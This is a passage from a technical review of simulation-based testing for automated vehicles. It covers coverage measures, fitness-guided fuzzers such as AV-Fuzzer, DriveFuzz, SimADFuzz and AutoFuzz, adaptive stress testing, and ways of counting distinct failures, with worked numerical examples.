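Another approach counts each passed test as evidence for a small region around it. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) defines the volume *V* of a test space as the product of the ranges of its continuous parameters, multiplied by the number of combinations of its discrete ones. The tester sets a tolerance *w* for each continuous parameter. A passed run counts as covering everything within *w* on either side, so its volume *V*₀ is the product of the widths 2*w*. The coverage ratio is the volume that the passed runs cover, divided by *V*. Full coverage needs at least *V* / *V*₀ runs, rounded up.

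The pedestrian test space has a volume of 8 × 30 = 240. With tolerances of 0.25 metres per second and 0.5 metres, each run covers 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so full coverage takes 480 runs. Halving both tolerances raises this to 1,920 runs. With tolerances of 4 metres per second and 15 metres, a single run in the middle of the space covers all of it.

A coverage ratio therefore means little without its tolerances, and the calculation doesn't show whether a given tolerance is safe. Zhao and colleagues say it is optimistic to assume that the field will find and accept a method for assigning volume to a single run. They also note that testers must separately confirm which crashes are unavoidable, because those crashes would otherwise keep the ratio below 100% even for perfect software.

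Mathematical proof can cover a continuous region without sampling it. In reachability analysis, for example, a tester calculates every state that the vehicles could reach from a range of initial states. If none of these is a collision, the entire range is safe in the model. The method requires equations for the vehicles and the driving software, and Zhao and colleagues name the complexity of such systems as a major limit on its use. The result applies only to the model, which is less realistic than a detailed simulation.

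### What lies behind a figure of 100%

Testers have no settled way to decide how much coverage is enough. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the PEGASUS project, which developed a scenario-based method for testing highly automated driving, found that combinatorial testing lacks a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage. A tester can therefore choose a coverage measure that is easy to satisfy.

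Chandra Shekar and Arab report "100% parameter space coverage" after 1,024 runs with CARLA's built-in driver. They divided five parameters into separate values:

| Parameter | Range | Step | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed of the ego vehicle | 20–50 km/h | 5 km/h | 7 |
| speed of the pedestrian or cyclist | 0.5–2.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 5 |
| angle of approach | 30–100° | 10° | 8 |
| initial distance | 10–50 m | 5 m | 9 |
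| time of appearance | 0–5 s | 1 s | 6 |

Their index is the average, across five parameters, of the fraction of available values that were tried. Every value appeared in at least one run, so the index came to 1.0. But the full grid has 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, and 1,024 runs can cover at most 6.8% of them. If the grid applies only to the 512 runs that involved a pedestrian or cyclist, the maximum falls to 3.4%.

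Nine runs would be enough to reach the same "100%" coverage. The first run would use the first value of every parameter, the second run the second value, and so on, returning to the start of any shorter list when it runs out. This is one-way testing, the weakest form of t-way testing. Covering all pairs of values would take at least 72 runs. Chandra Shekar and Arab also calculated that they had tested 87% of the high-risk combinations, so 13% remained untested despite the "100%" coverage. Running the full grid would have been feasible, since 15,120 runs at 22.5 seconds each take less than four days on one simulator.

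Even that grid would have left wide gaps. At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle travels almost 14 metres in the second between two neighbouring appearance times. If a pedestrian steps out halfway through that second, the ego vehicle is about 7 metres from where it would be when the pedestrian appears in either of the nearest tests.

### Failures outside the parameters

A denser grid doesn't help if the cause of a failure is not among the parameters. Anything the tester leaves out keeps the same value in every run. If no parameter sets the depth of the water on the road, for example, a search over speeds and positions never shows whether the ego vehicle stops in front of a flooded underpass. The same is true of targeted search, which chooses tests from the same space.

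In 2022, Ramakrishna and colleagues showed the effect of adding parameters by testing Learning by Cheating, a driving network that had scored 100% on the original CARLA benchmark. When they varied the weather and introduced sensor faults, such as a partly covered camera, they found a range of failures. The network's perfect score on the benchmark's own routes and conditions didn't extend to the new ones.

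A more recent benchmark, *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker et al., 2026), pairs each ordinary CARLA route with one that adds something unfamiliar at the same place. *BLUE* (2026) reports 100 such pairs, on routes that average 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting points, traffic and destination. The second might add an animal that crosses the road, an obstacle with an unusual appearance, or a complete blockage that requires the vehicle to stop. If the software passes the first route and fails the second, the added element is the likely cause. Both routes could have the same value for every road and traffic parameter on a standard list, so even an exhaustive search of those parameters would include only the first.

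The benchmark measures the loss as the percentage change in a score from the ordinary routes to the altered ones. If a system completed 80% of the ordinary routes and 60% of the altered ones, the change would be −25%. The benchmark's 17 scenario types are also a list that people wrote, and a system can fail when it encounters something that isn't on it.

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) checks which of 95 types of traffic conflict, taken from a study of human drivers, occur in recordings from a self-driving vehicle. People first label a small number of clips, each about ten seconds long. A large vision-language model, trained further on those labels, then labels many more. A small model learns to predict the labels from data that the vehicle's perception software has already computed, so it needs little compute to run. A type that never appears in the recordings is an obvious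 candidate for new tests, but the method can't detect dangers outside the 95 types.

Adding a parameter for every conceivable danger isn't practical either. One extra parameter for water depth, with ten values, would extend the search of the six-parameter grid from 260 days to about seven years.

### Cheaper runs and learned estimates

A tester can save computing time by running some test cases in a simpler simulator. Experiments by Sorokin and colleagues showed that using only the simpler simulator misses many failures. Their method, SimFusion, uses it only when it is likely to give the same verdict as the detailed one. They first ran 592 test cases in both kinds of simulator. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. They used these results to train a classifier that estimates the probability of a match from a test case's parameters. During the search,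 SimFusion uses the simpler simulator if this probability is above 0.8, and the detailed one otherwise.

In the same amount of search time, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only detailed simulators, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took another 7.4 hours, which is worthwhile only if the tester reuses the classifier over several searches.

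An exhaustive search saves less time. Even if every run were four times as fast, the largest speed-up that Sorokin and colleagues measured, the million test cases would still take 65 days, and adding one parameter with ten values would more than cancel the speed-up. The search would also no longer be exhaustive for the detailed simulator, because the tester would record some of its failures as passes. When Sorokin and colleagues re-ran a sample of test cases that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for the crossing pedestrian and 16% for FrenetiX. These samples came from searches that concentrate on dangerous situations, so the share would probably be lower over a whole grid.

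Learned estimates save more, because they replace most of the runs. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) introduces GUARD, which estimates the probability of a pass at every point in the test space without dividing it into a grid. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested point from nearby tests, with less certainty the farther away they are. The tester sets a probability threshold that divides the space into a part that should pass and a part that may fail. GUARD then chooses runs that help locate the boundary. If an oncoming car causes no crash at 10 and 12 metres per second but does at 16, the tester learns more from a run at 14 than from one at 11.

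Tu and colleagues report that GUARD did significantly better than existing methods in several scenarios with many parameters, by measures they introduced in the same paper. It doesn't need ten times as many runs for each added parameter, as a grid does, but most of its coverage consists of predictions. *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* criticises using such models in safety tests without questioning their accuracy. A Gaussian process usually assumes that nearby test cases have similar results, and this assumption is weakest where a small change makes the software fail. If it learned only from the runs with boxes at least 0.2 metres from the lane, all of which pass, it would probably also predict a pass at the edge of the lane, where Apollo stops permanently.

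## Guiding the search toward a crash

An oracle gives the same result whether the ego vehicle passes an NPC with ten metres to spare or with half a metre. A fitness function scores each run by how close it came to a failure, and the search keeps changing the test cases with the best scores. Suppose the smallest gap to an oncoming car is 9 metres when that car drives at 10 metres per second, 5 metres at 12 and 1.5 metres at 14. No run has failed, but the tester has good reason to try 15 next rather than 8.

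Guiding the search works only if the score that guides it changes gradually as scenarios get closer to a failure, which is why PlanFuzz had to measure closeness inside the planning code.

### AV-Fuzzer's safety potential

*AV-FUZZER* (Li et al., 2020) used a genetic algorithm to search for crashes of Apollo 3.5. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and produces each new generation by recombining and altering the better ones. AV-Fuzzer treats each test case as a chromosome and each manoeuvre of an NPC at a given time as a gene.

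According to Kim and colleagues, who examined the published code, a test case has two NPC cars with fixed starting positions and is divided into five time slices. In each slice, each car has a target speed and a manoeuvre, such as driving straight on or changing to the left or right lane. Speeds are whole numbers from 0 to 41 metres per second and there are three manoeuvres, so there are (42 × 3)¹⁰, or about 10²¹, possible test cases. Each takes 3.6 minutes to run, so ten hours is enough for 167.

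AV-Fuzzer scores a run by its safety potential:

δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop

*d*_safe is the greatest distance the ego vehicle can travel without hitting anything. *d*_stop is the distance it needs to stop under the hardest comfortable braking. At 15 metres per second, with a comfortable deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, *d*_stop is 22.5 metres. With 30 metres of free road ahead, δ is 30 − 22.5 = 7.5 metres. If an NPC then cuts in 12 metres ahead, δ falls to −10.5 metres. Comfortable braking is no longer enough, but the ego vehicle may still avoid a crash if it brakes harder or the NPC keeps moving. AV-Fuzzer calculates δ four times per second, both along and across the direction of travel, and uses the lowest value in the run as the fitness.

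### One generation, step by step

This made-up example has a population of four test cases on a three-lane road, with the ego vehicle in the middle lane. AV-Fuzzer selects test cases with a roulette wheel that has wider slots for higher scores. Li, Li and colleagues look for low values of δ but don't explain how they convert δ into a score, so the example uses 40 − δ.

| Test case | Lowest δ | Score | Share of the wheel | Times drawn |
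|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 m | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| B | 20 m | 20 | 20% | 1 |
| C | 10 m | 30 | 30% | 1 |
| D | 0 m | 40 | 40% | 2 |

Four spins of the wheel select D twice and never select A. In D, the first NPC moves from the left lane into the ego vehicle's lane at 12 metres per second, while the second speeds away on the right. In C, the first NPC speeds away and the second stays beside the ego vehicle in the right lane.

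Next, with a probability of 0.4, AV-Fuzzer performs crossover, swapping an NPC between two test cases. Here it exchanges the second NPC of C with that of one copy of D. In the new D, one car cuts in from the left and another blocks the right lane, so the ego vehicle can't swerve right. In the new C, both cars drive off and nothing happens. Then, with a probability of 0.3, mutation replaces a randomly chosen gene. In the new D, it lowers the first NPC's speed after the lane change from 12 to 6 metres per second.

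The simulator runs the changed test cases. The lowest δ is −8 metres in the new D and 34 metres in the new C, which gives scores of 48 and 6. B and the unchanged copy of D keep their scores of 20 and 40. D and its offspring therefore take up 77% of the wheel, up from 40% one generation earlier.

The near miss in the new D also triggers the local fuzzer. AV-Fuzzer pauses the main search, fills a separate population with copies of this test case, the seed, and mutates them at twice the usual rate. In the experiments, each local search ran for five generations. Suppose one copy slows the first NPC to 3 metres per second and the ego vehicle hits it. AV-Fuzzer saves that test case as a failure, then resumes the main search with the best result of the local search in place of the seed.

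AV-Fuzzer restarts its search when the fitness is no better than the average of the last five generations. It generates 1,000 random test cases, calculates the NPCs' paths in each without running a simulation, and starts again from the cases whose paths differ most from all earlier ones.

### What AV-Fuzzer found in 2020

Li, Li and colleagues compared AV-Fuzzer with random manoeuvres and with adaptive stress testing, a method based on reinforcement learning. They ran each method for ten hours on a motorway and ten in a city, and later extended the runs to 200 hours in total.

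| Method | Crashes on the motorway, 10 h | Crashes in the city, 10 h | Types of crash, 200 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| adaptive stress testing | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| random manoeuvres | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The paper doesn't mention repeating any of the searches, so a difference as small as 5 to 3 could be luck. AV-Fuzzer's lead in the number of types found after 200 hours is more convincing. In one type, Apollo estimated the speed of a car drifting into its lane at zero when the car was moving at 4.56 metres per second. In another, its perception module mistook two cars side by side for one.

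Li, Li and colleagues judged all the crashes to be avoidable and Apollo's fault. This seems to conflict with the later count, in which the ego vehicle was not to blame for 79% of AV-Fuzzer's crashes. Their judgment also looks doubtful for one of the five crash types, in which the car ahead of Apollo runs into a stationary car and stops instantly. Apollo starts to brake 7.3 metres away at 41 km/h, but needs at least 8.75 metres to stop. They suggest that Apollo could have steered into the next lane, if that lane was free.

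### DriveFuzz and reckless driving

AV-Fuzzer varies only the manoeuvres of two cars and detects only collisions between vehicles. DriveFuzz, from 2022, also varies pedestrians, the weather, and the size and friction of slippery patches. The tester can choose a theme for the mutations:

- NPCs that make sudden manoeuvres, such as cutting in
- increasingly dense but lawful traffic
- road users that stand still or move in a straight line regardless of traffic
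- slippery patches alone

If a run passes, DriveFuzz calculates a driving-quality score from it:

score = −(*ha* + *hb* + *ht* + *os* + *us* + *c* / *md*)

The first three terms count hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turns. The next two count oversteer, in which the vehicle turns more than the driver steers, and understeer, in which it turns less. Acceleration or braking is hard if it reaches 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity. DriveFuzz counts every frame of the simulation in which it occurs, so a long skid counts more than a short one. *md* is the smallest distance to another road user, and *c* is a weight that the tester sets. A lower score means worse driving, and DriveFuzz builds on the test case with the lowest score.

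The choice of *c* can reverse the ranking of two runs. Suppose that in the first run the ego vehicle brakes hard for six frames and turns hard for three, but comes no closer than 2 metres to anyone. In the second, it drives smoothly and passes a pedestrian at half a metre. With *c* = 1, the scores are −9.5 and −2, so the search continues from the first run. With *c* = 10, they are −14 and −20, so it continues from the second.

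The other terms let DriveFuzz find failures that involve no other road user. One system Kim and colleagues tested was Behavior Agent, the driver built into CARLA. When its wheels lost grip on a slippery patch, it kept accelerating to reach its target speed, then shot forward out of control once the tyres gripped again. A fitness function based only on distances to other vehicles would not guide the search toward putting a slippery patch there.

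Kim and colleagues replayed each failure and traced it through the software to find the underlying bug. They found 30 new bugs in the two driving systems and three in CARLA, and they rediscovered a known one in Autoware. Of the 30 new bugs, more than half were in planning:

| Layer | Autoware | Behavior Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1 | 0 |
| Perception | 6 | 2 |
| Planning | 8 | 9 |
| Actuation (steering, throttle and brake) | 2 | 2 |
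| Total | 17 | 13 |

The sensing bug made Autoware miss small objects on the road when it combined camera and LiDAR data. One of Autoware's perception bugs appeared at the foot of a steep hill, where the LiDAR detected the flat road ahead and Autoware mistook it for an obstacle and stopped permanently. Behavior Agent's planner looked for obstacles only in its current lane, so it ignored cars in the lane it was about to enter. A badly chosen setting caused an actuation bug in Autoware, making it cut sharp right turns and drive over the kerb. One CARLA map listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as a usable lane.

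When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed ten of the 33 new bugs. Four of the others are debatable because the driving system's only failure is that it doesn't try to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side or from behind. A driver usually isn't at fault for being hit from behind, although a system that detects the approaching car could sometimes get out of its way.

Kim and colleagues ran DriveFuzz on Autoware for six hours with the score and six hours without it, three times each, starting from the same seed. It found an average of 19 failures with the score and 10 without. The 19 failures came from just three bugs, one of which the seed had already revealed. The experiment therefore shows that the score speeds up the search for further failures, but it provides little evidence about whether the score helps find new faults.

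They also argue that AV-Fuzzer would miss 26 of the 34 bugs, because it can't vary the conditions that trigger them or detect their effects. They concluded this from AV-Fuzzer's code and didn't test it by running AV-Fuzzer on the same systems.

### The most likely crash

AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz count any crash as a failure, however improbable the events that led to it. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely path to a failure because, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) explains, engineers need to know which failures are most likely as well as whether a failure is possible. The method was first applied to aircraft collision avoidance.

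Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the method on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They treat the pedestrian's behaviour as a sequence of decisions. At each time step, a program called the solver chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and adds errors to the car's sensor readings. The simulator advances by one step, and the solver receives a reward:

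- 0 if there is a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance between car and pedestrian if time runs out without one
- −log(1 + *M*) at every other step

*M* measures how unusual the chosen action is, roughly in standard deviations from the pedestrian's expected action. The large penalty pushes the solver to cause a collision, and the small ones push it to do so with ordinary behaviour.

The exact form of the small penalty affects which crash the solver ranks higher. Suppose two sequences end in a collision. In the first, the pedestrian's behaviour is mildly unusual (*M* = 1) for ten steps. In the second, it is wildly unusual (*M* = 5) for three steps and as expected the rest of the time. With natural logarithms, the penalties total 6.9 and 5.4, so the solver ranks the second sequence higher. But Koren and colleagues assume a normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability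 falls by *M*²/2 at each step. The totals are then −5 and −37.5, which makes the first sequence vastly more likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) subtracts *M* itself, which gives −10 and −15 and ranks the two sequences correctly.

The result also depends on how realistic the pedestrian model is. In Koren and colleagues' model, the average pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed and in the same direction whatever the car does. They name a better model as future work. If real pedestrians hesitate when a car approaches, the crash that the solver ranks as most likely may be rare.

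Koren and colleagues compared two solvers. Monte Carlo tree search samples possible sequences of decisions and explores the promising ones further, while deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the actions. Both found collisions, but deep reinforcement learning found more likely ones in fewer simulation steps. The car was easy to make crash because it followed a simple formula that ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, which the researchers acknowledge isn't safe.

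AV-Fuzzer found more crashes than adaptive stress testing in a 2020 comparison, but this result is less meaningful because the two methods have different aims and the comparison ignored how likely the crashes were. Li, Li and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning needs to encounter the same situations repeatedly, which rarely happens in a detailed simulator.

Corso and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. They changed the reward so that a collision counts only if the car has also broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe distances and proper reactions. They trained one solver with each reward and sampled 1,000 action sequences from each solver. The car was not at fault in the most common type of collision found with the original reward, but with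 the new reward it had behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the drive. Some improvement was to be expected, because the same rules defined both the reward and the measure of success.

### The same crash again and again

Corso and colleagues describe a second problem, which is that adaptive stress testing keeps finding failures similar to those it has already found. Genetic search has the same weakness. In the made-up generation, D and its offspring grew from 40% to 77% of the wheel in one round. After a few more rounds, almost every test case would descend from D, and each new crash would be another version of the same cut-in.

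AV-Fuzzer's 200-hour search in 2020 fits this pattern. The first 20 hours produced 13 crashes of five types. The next 180 hours produced 46 more crashes but no new types, even though the fuzzer restarts when it gets stuck. Li, Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the search was saturated.

A February 2026 comparison suggests another explanation. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AV-Fuzzer and their own method on Apollo 7.0, using the same straight road and 1,600 search steps for each. AV-Fuzzer levelled off at five types of collision on average, while their method found eleven. AV-Fuzzer therefore stopped finding new types well before it had found them all, and the same may have happened in 2020.

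Kim and colleagues acknowledge that DriveFuzz can get stuck this way too. One remedy is to reward diversity directly, as Corso and colleagues do with a bonus for crashes whose trajectories differ from earlier ones. Other methods change how the search evaluates a run and what it mutates.

### SimADFuzz: predicting violations from the whole drive

A fitness function often scores a whole drive by its worst moment. *SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) gives the example of a car at a T-junction that brakes for a vehicle turning left and then for another turning right. The smallest gaps are 5 and 7 metres. A fitness function based on minimum distance records only the 5 metres, so it gives this drive the same score as one with a single encounter at 5 metres, even though this drive has two chances for a crash.

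The fuzzer SimADFuzz records each vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and heading throughout the drive. A Transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, uses this record to estimate the probability of a violation. Its training data was 1,000 drives of up to two minutes each.

SimADFuzz combines this estimate with the minimum distance, the number of distinct violations, and a prediction based on the shape of the road. It favours test cases that no other test case beats on every measure. Suppose X has a predicted violation probability of 80% and a minimum distance of 6 metres, Y has 50% and 2 metres, and Z has 40% and 5 metres. Considering only these two measures, Z ranks lower because Y beats it on both. X and Y both rank at the top, which keeps two different kinds of danger in the population.

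SimADFuzz bases its mutations on distance. It removes NPC vehicles that travel less than 10 metres in the whole run or keep moving away from the ego vehicle. It replaces them with vehicles on new random routes and alters the remaining vehicles' routes. For instance, it replaces a car waiting at a long red light with one that may cross the ego vehicle's path.

Yang and colleagues tested InterFuser on CARLA's Town03 map, giving each fuzzer six hours. One baseline, TM-Fuzzer, manages the surrounding traffic to increase encounters with the ego vehicle.

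| Fuzzer | Unique violations in 6 h | Share of the map's waypoints that the ego vehicle reached |
|---|---|---|
| SimADFuzz | 35 | 61% |
| TM-Fuzzer | 26 | 25% |
| DriveFuzz | 18 | 14% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 3 | 3% |

The term "unique" is generous here, because two violations count as different if they occur far enough apart in time (10 seconds) or place (30 metres). The same fault can therefore count again at the next junction, which favours a fuzzer that sends the ego vehicle to many parts of the map. AV-Fuzzer never changes the ego vehicle's route, so it has little chance of scoring well on this measure.

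Only four of the 35 violations SimADFuzz found were collisions. In 20 cases the ego vehicle crossed a lane marking illegally, and in 11 it got stuck. Those 31 cases fall into four situations, two for each kind of violation, going by Yang and colleagues' descriptions.

In a separate three-hour test, the full version found 24 violations, and a version that selected and mutated test cases at random found 14. This is better evidence for the method because both versions could change the ego vehicle's route. However, Yang and colleagues don't report repeating either experiment, and generating the training drives took extra simulation time.

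### From conflicts to collisions

Chen and colleagues change the search to look first for conflicts, which they define as two vehicles reaching the same place within 3 seconds of each other. Conflicts are much more common than near-collisions, so the search has more directions to explore.

The first stage is a genetic search that uses the number of conflicts in a test case as its fitness. It also looks for places that the ego vehicle and an NPC both reach, up to 15 seconds apart, and brings their arrival times closer together. Suppose an NPC has 100 metres to go at 10 metres per second, and the ego vehicle reaches the same place after 6 seconds. The NPC arrives 4 seconds later, which is too late for a conflict. The fuzzer raises the NPC's speed by 1 metre per second for the whole approach, which cuts the difference to 3.1 seconds. Another increase of the same size cuts it to 2.3 seconds and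 creates a conflict.

After five rounds, the second stage takes the test case with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into collisions. If the NPC arrives first, the fuzzer slows it down or makes it brake in the last second. If the ego vehicle arrives first, the fuzzer speeds the NPC up. When both travel in the same lane, it changes only NPCs that are ahead of the ego vehicle, since a crash caused by one behind would probably not be the driving software's fault. The fitness in this stage is

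*F* = average of (3 − Δ*t*) + (3 − smallest Δ*t*)

where Δ*t* is the difference between the two arrival times, in seconds, for each conflict. With three conflicts at 2.5, 2 and 0.5 seconds, *F* is 1.33 + 2.5 = 3.83. Shortening the closest conflict by 0.3 seconds adds 0.4 to *F*, while doing the same to the 2.5-second conflict adds only 0.1. The search therefore concentrates on the most dangerous conflict but still gains from the others. In half of the mutations, the fuzzer targets the conflict with the shortest time, and in the other half it picks one at random, so a single test case can lead to several kinds of crash.

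In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 with two NPCs on the longest straight road in LGSVL's San Francisco map, repeating each search three times. One baseline was MOSAT, a fuzzer that mutates whole patterns of manoeuvres.

| Average per search of 1,600 steps | Conflict method | AV-Fuzzer | MOSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 310 | 302 | 266 |
| Types of collision | 11 | 5 | 9 |
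| Steps to the first collision | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Steps until the last new type | 1,045 | 699 | 802 |

The conflict method and AV-Fuzzer caused almost the same number of collisions, about one in every five steps, but the conflict method found more types of collision. Its three searches found 9, 12 and 11 types, while the best AV-Fuzzer search found 6 and the best MOSAT search found 10. The conflict method's lead over MOSAT is small, since its weakest search found fewer types than MOSAT's best.

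Chen and colleagues sorted the collisions by hand, based on the vehicles' trajectories and actions. Two types may therefore result from the same fault, and another team might group the collisions differently. The results also come from an old version of Apollo, run in a simulator that LG had stopped developing four years earlier.

Leaving out the first stage reduced the number of collision types found from 11 to 7. Also replacing the targeted mutations with random ones reduced it to 4, so both parts contribute to the variety. In one of the full searches, three collision types came from a single test case in which an NPC changed lanes and then drove straight on. Its path conflicted with the ego vehicle's at several places and times, and changing the NPC's behaviour at each of them led to a different crash.

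Chen and colleagues also tested the method on the full San Francisco map, with three NPCs and random starting positions. The method found 12 to 14 types per search, compared with an average of 11 for Legend, which uses a large language model to turn accident reports into test cases. Legend found its first collision in 11 steps, compared with 20 for the method, and Chen and colleagues expect Legend to improve with a larger and more varied set of reports.

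## Guiding the search toward different failures

A single fault can cause many failures, so the number of failures is a poor measure of how many problems a search has found. For example, the 123 violations that Huai and colleagues attributed to Apollo came from eight types of bug. A fuzzer that looks for different failures needs a rule for deciding when two failures are different, and published fuzzers use very different rules.

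### Three crashes, five ways to count them

Suppose a fuzzer finds three crashes. In each, the ego vehicle turns left on a green light without giving way.

- Crash 1: The ego vehicle hits an oncoming car. A waiting van had hidden the car for a second, and the perception module dropped it from its list of objects.
- Crash 2: At another junction, at night and in rain, the ego vehicle hits an oncoming cyclist. A bus had hidden the cyclist for a second, and the perception module dropped the cyclist from its list.
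- Crash 3: Everything is as in crash 1, except that the oncoming car drives 1 metre per second faster and gets past the van sooner. Nothing hides it, but the perception module places it ten metres too far away.

| What makes two failures different | How the crashes group | Count |
|---|---|---|
| distance between the inputs | 1 and 3 together, 2 apart | 2 |
| type of collision | 1 and 3 together, 2 apart | 2 |
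| broken traffic rule | all together | 1 |
| responsible module | all together | 1 |
| root cause | 1 and 2 together, 3 apart | 2 |

The developer has two faults to fix, the forgotten objects and the wrong distance, and only grouping the crashes by root cause separates them that way. Grouping by the distance between inputs also gives two groups, but it puts together two crashes that need different repairs and separates two that need the same one.

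Fuzzers still rarely use root causes, because a person has to work through the logs to find them. A program can compare two inputs in a fraction of a second, and it can usually identify the type of collision and the broken rule from the recorded drive. If it has access to what each module computed, it can usually identify the responsible module too.

### AutoFuzz and the distance between inputs

*Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) introduces AutoFuzz, which distinguishes failures by their inputs. It treats a test case as a list of fields, such as the colour and speed of a car. Two violations of the same kind, either collisions or departures from the lane or road, count as unique if a large enough share of their fields differ, and the tester sets that share. Any two colours that aren't identical count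 as different, but numbers have to differ by a set fraction of their range. If that fraction is 15% and speeds run from 0 to 10 metres per second, then 3 and 4 metres per second count as the same speed.

AutoFuzz takes the fields it varies from the simulator's programming interface. To place a pedestrian, for example, CARLA requires a pedestrian model, a position and a direction. Zhong and colleagues turn such requirements into a grammar, a template that lists every field, its permitted range and any constraints between fields. A constraint might limit one car to half the speed of another. AutoFuzz follows the template to avoid wasting time on test cases that the simulator would reject. A right turn behind a slowing car has 26 fields to vary, and crossing a junction without traffic lights has 47.

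AutoFuzz first runs 500 simulations chosen by a genetic algorithm. It uses the results to train a small neural network that estimates how likely a new test case is to end in a violation. For each new generation, the genetic algorithm proposes candidates, and AutoFuzz removes those too similar to violations it has already found. The network ranks the rest, and the simulator runs the top candidates. AutoFuzz then retrains the network with the new results.

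Before the run, AutoFuzz also changes the candidates that have lower estimates. It calculates how the estimate would respond to a small change in each field and moves the test case in the direction that raises it:

*x*′ = *x* + *λ* × ∂*f*/∂*x*

Here *x* is the test case, *f* the network's estimate and *λ* the step size. Suppose the estimate is 0.4 and every field runs from 0 to 1. The slope is −0.6 for the speed of the car ahead and 0.3 for the density of the fog. With *λ* = 0.1, AutoFuzz lowers the speed by 0.06 and raises the fog by 0.03, which should bring the estimate to about 0.45. It repeats this until the estimate passes 0.9, it reaches the step limit or the test case comes too close to a known violation. If a step would break any of the grammar's constraints, AutoFuzz replaces it with the nearest change that satisfies them.

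These slopes describe AutoFuzz's network, and the simulator may behave differently. In one test, the driving network Learning by Cheating followed a car that blocked its view of a pedestrian. It hit the pedestrian when the car ahead drove at 3 metres per second, but not at 2 or 4. At 4 it detected the pedestrian earlier, and at 2 it was moving slowly enough to stop. If AutoFuzz had seen only the runs at 2 and 4, its network would have had little basis for a high estimate at 3.

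Zhong and colleagues compared AutoFuzz with several other search methods in four traffic situations, repeating each search six times. In each situation, AutoFuzz found 41 to 135 more unique violations than the best alternative, an increase of 10 to 39%. Their version of AV-Fuzzer found fewer violations than the genetic algorithm found in AutoFuzz's preparatory stage.

The number of unique violations depends heavily on the thresholds. Zhong and colleagues varied them in searches of 300 simulations:

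| Share of fields that must differ | Required difference in a number | AutoFuzz | Best of two other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% of its range | 175 | 138 |
| 50% | 10% | 169 | 131 |
| 50% | 20% | 35 | 31 |
| 75% | 5% | 26 | 16 |
| 75% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The count is zero at that setting because AutoFuzz could no longer generate a test case different enough from the earlier ones, not because the car stopped crashing. AutoFuzz found the most unique violations wherever any were found, but a figure such as "175 unique violations" has no meaning without its thresholds.

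A repair experiment suggests that many of these violations share a cause. For each of four situations, Zhong and colleagues retrained the Learning by Cheating network on 47 to 91 drives in which another driving program had correctly handled a test case that the network had failed. They then ran the retrained network on 100 other test cases it had failed before, and it passed 75 to 100 of them. Training on so few examples probably wouldn't have fixed that many failures if each had a separate cause. The experiment tested only earlier failures, so it doesn't show whether retraining made the network worse at situations it used to handle.

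AutoFuzz also found 76 unique collisions in 240 simulations of Apollo 6.0, compared with 51 for the best alternative. Zhong and colleagues investigated two of the 76. In one, Apollo detected a pedestrian too late to stop. In the other, it tracked an oncoming truck reliably but planned its own speed badly. The 76 collisions therefore had at least two causes, but the total number of causes is unknown.

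### LawBreaker and the ways to break a law

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) uses traffic law to define what counts as a different failure. It expresses Chinese traffic laws as formulas in temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always" and "at some point" to ordinary logic. The formulas describe the road from the driver's position, so testers can apply a rule about "the traffic light ahead" at any junction without rewriting it for each map.

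LawBreaker works out the different ways to break each formula. For example, a simplified rule requires the speed to be below 30 km/h whenever there is fog or heavy rain. A driver can break it by going too fast in fog or by going too fast in heavy rain, so LawBreaker lists two targets. It also lists two targets when a law imposes two duties, since neglecting either one is a violation. The laws that Sun and colleagues tested yield 82 targets.

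For each target, a robustness score measures how close a run came to it. Part of the yellow-light rule in Article 38 looks like this, slightly simplified:

always (yellow and near → speed below 0.5 km/h within 3 steps)

"Near" means that the ego vehicle is close to the stop line but hasn't reached it. The way to break the rule is therefore

at some point (yellow and near and speed at least 0.5 km/h throughout the next 3 steps)

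The score takes the largest value over time for "at some point" and the smallest value for both "throughout" and "and". When the light is yellow and the vehicle is near the line, the score is the lowest speed in that period minus 0.5. A score of zero or more counts as a violation.

| Speed when the light turns yellow and at the next three steps | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 5, 3 km/h | 2.5 | violation |
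| 6, 4, 2, 0.2 km/h | −0.3 | pass |
| 5, 2, 0, 0 km/h | −0.5 | pass |

The search would continue from the run that scored −0.3. But every run in which the vehicle stops completely within three steps scores −0.5, whether it stops easily or only just in time. The score for this rule therefore gives the search little guidance until the vehicle almost fails to stop.

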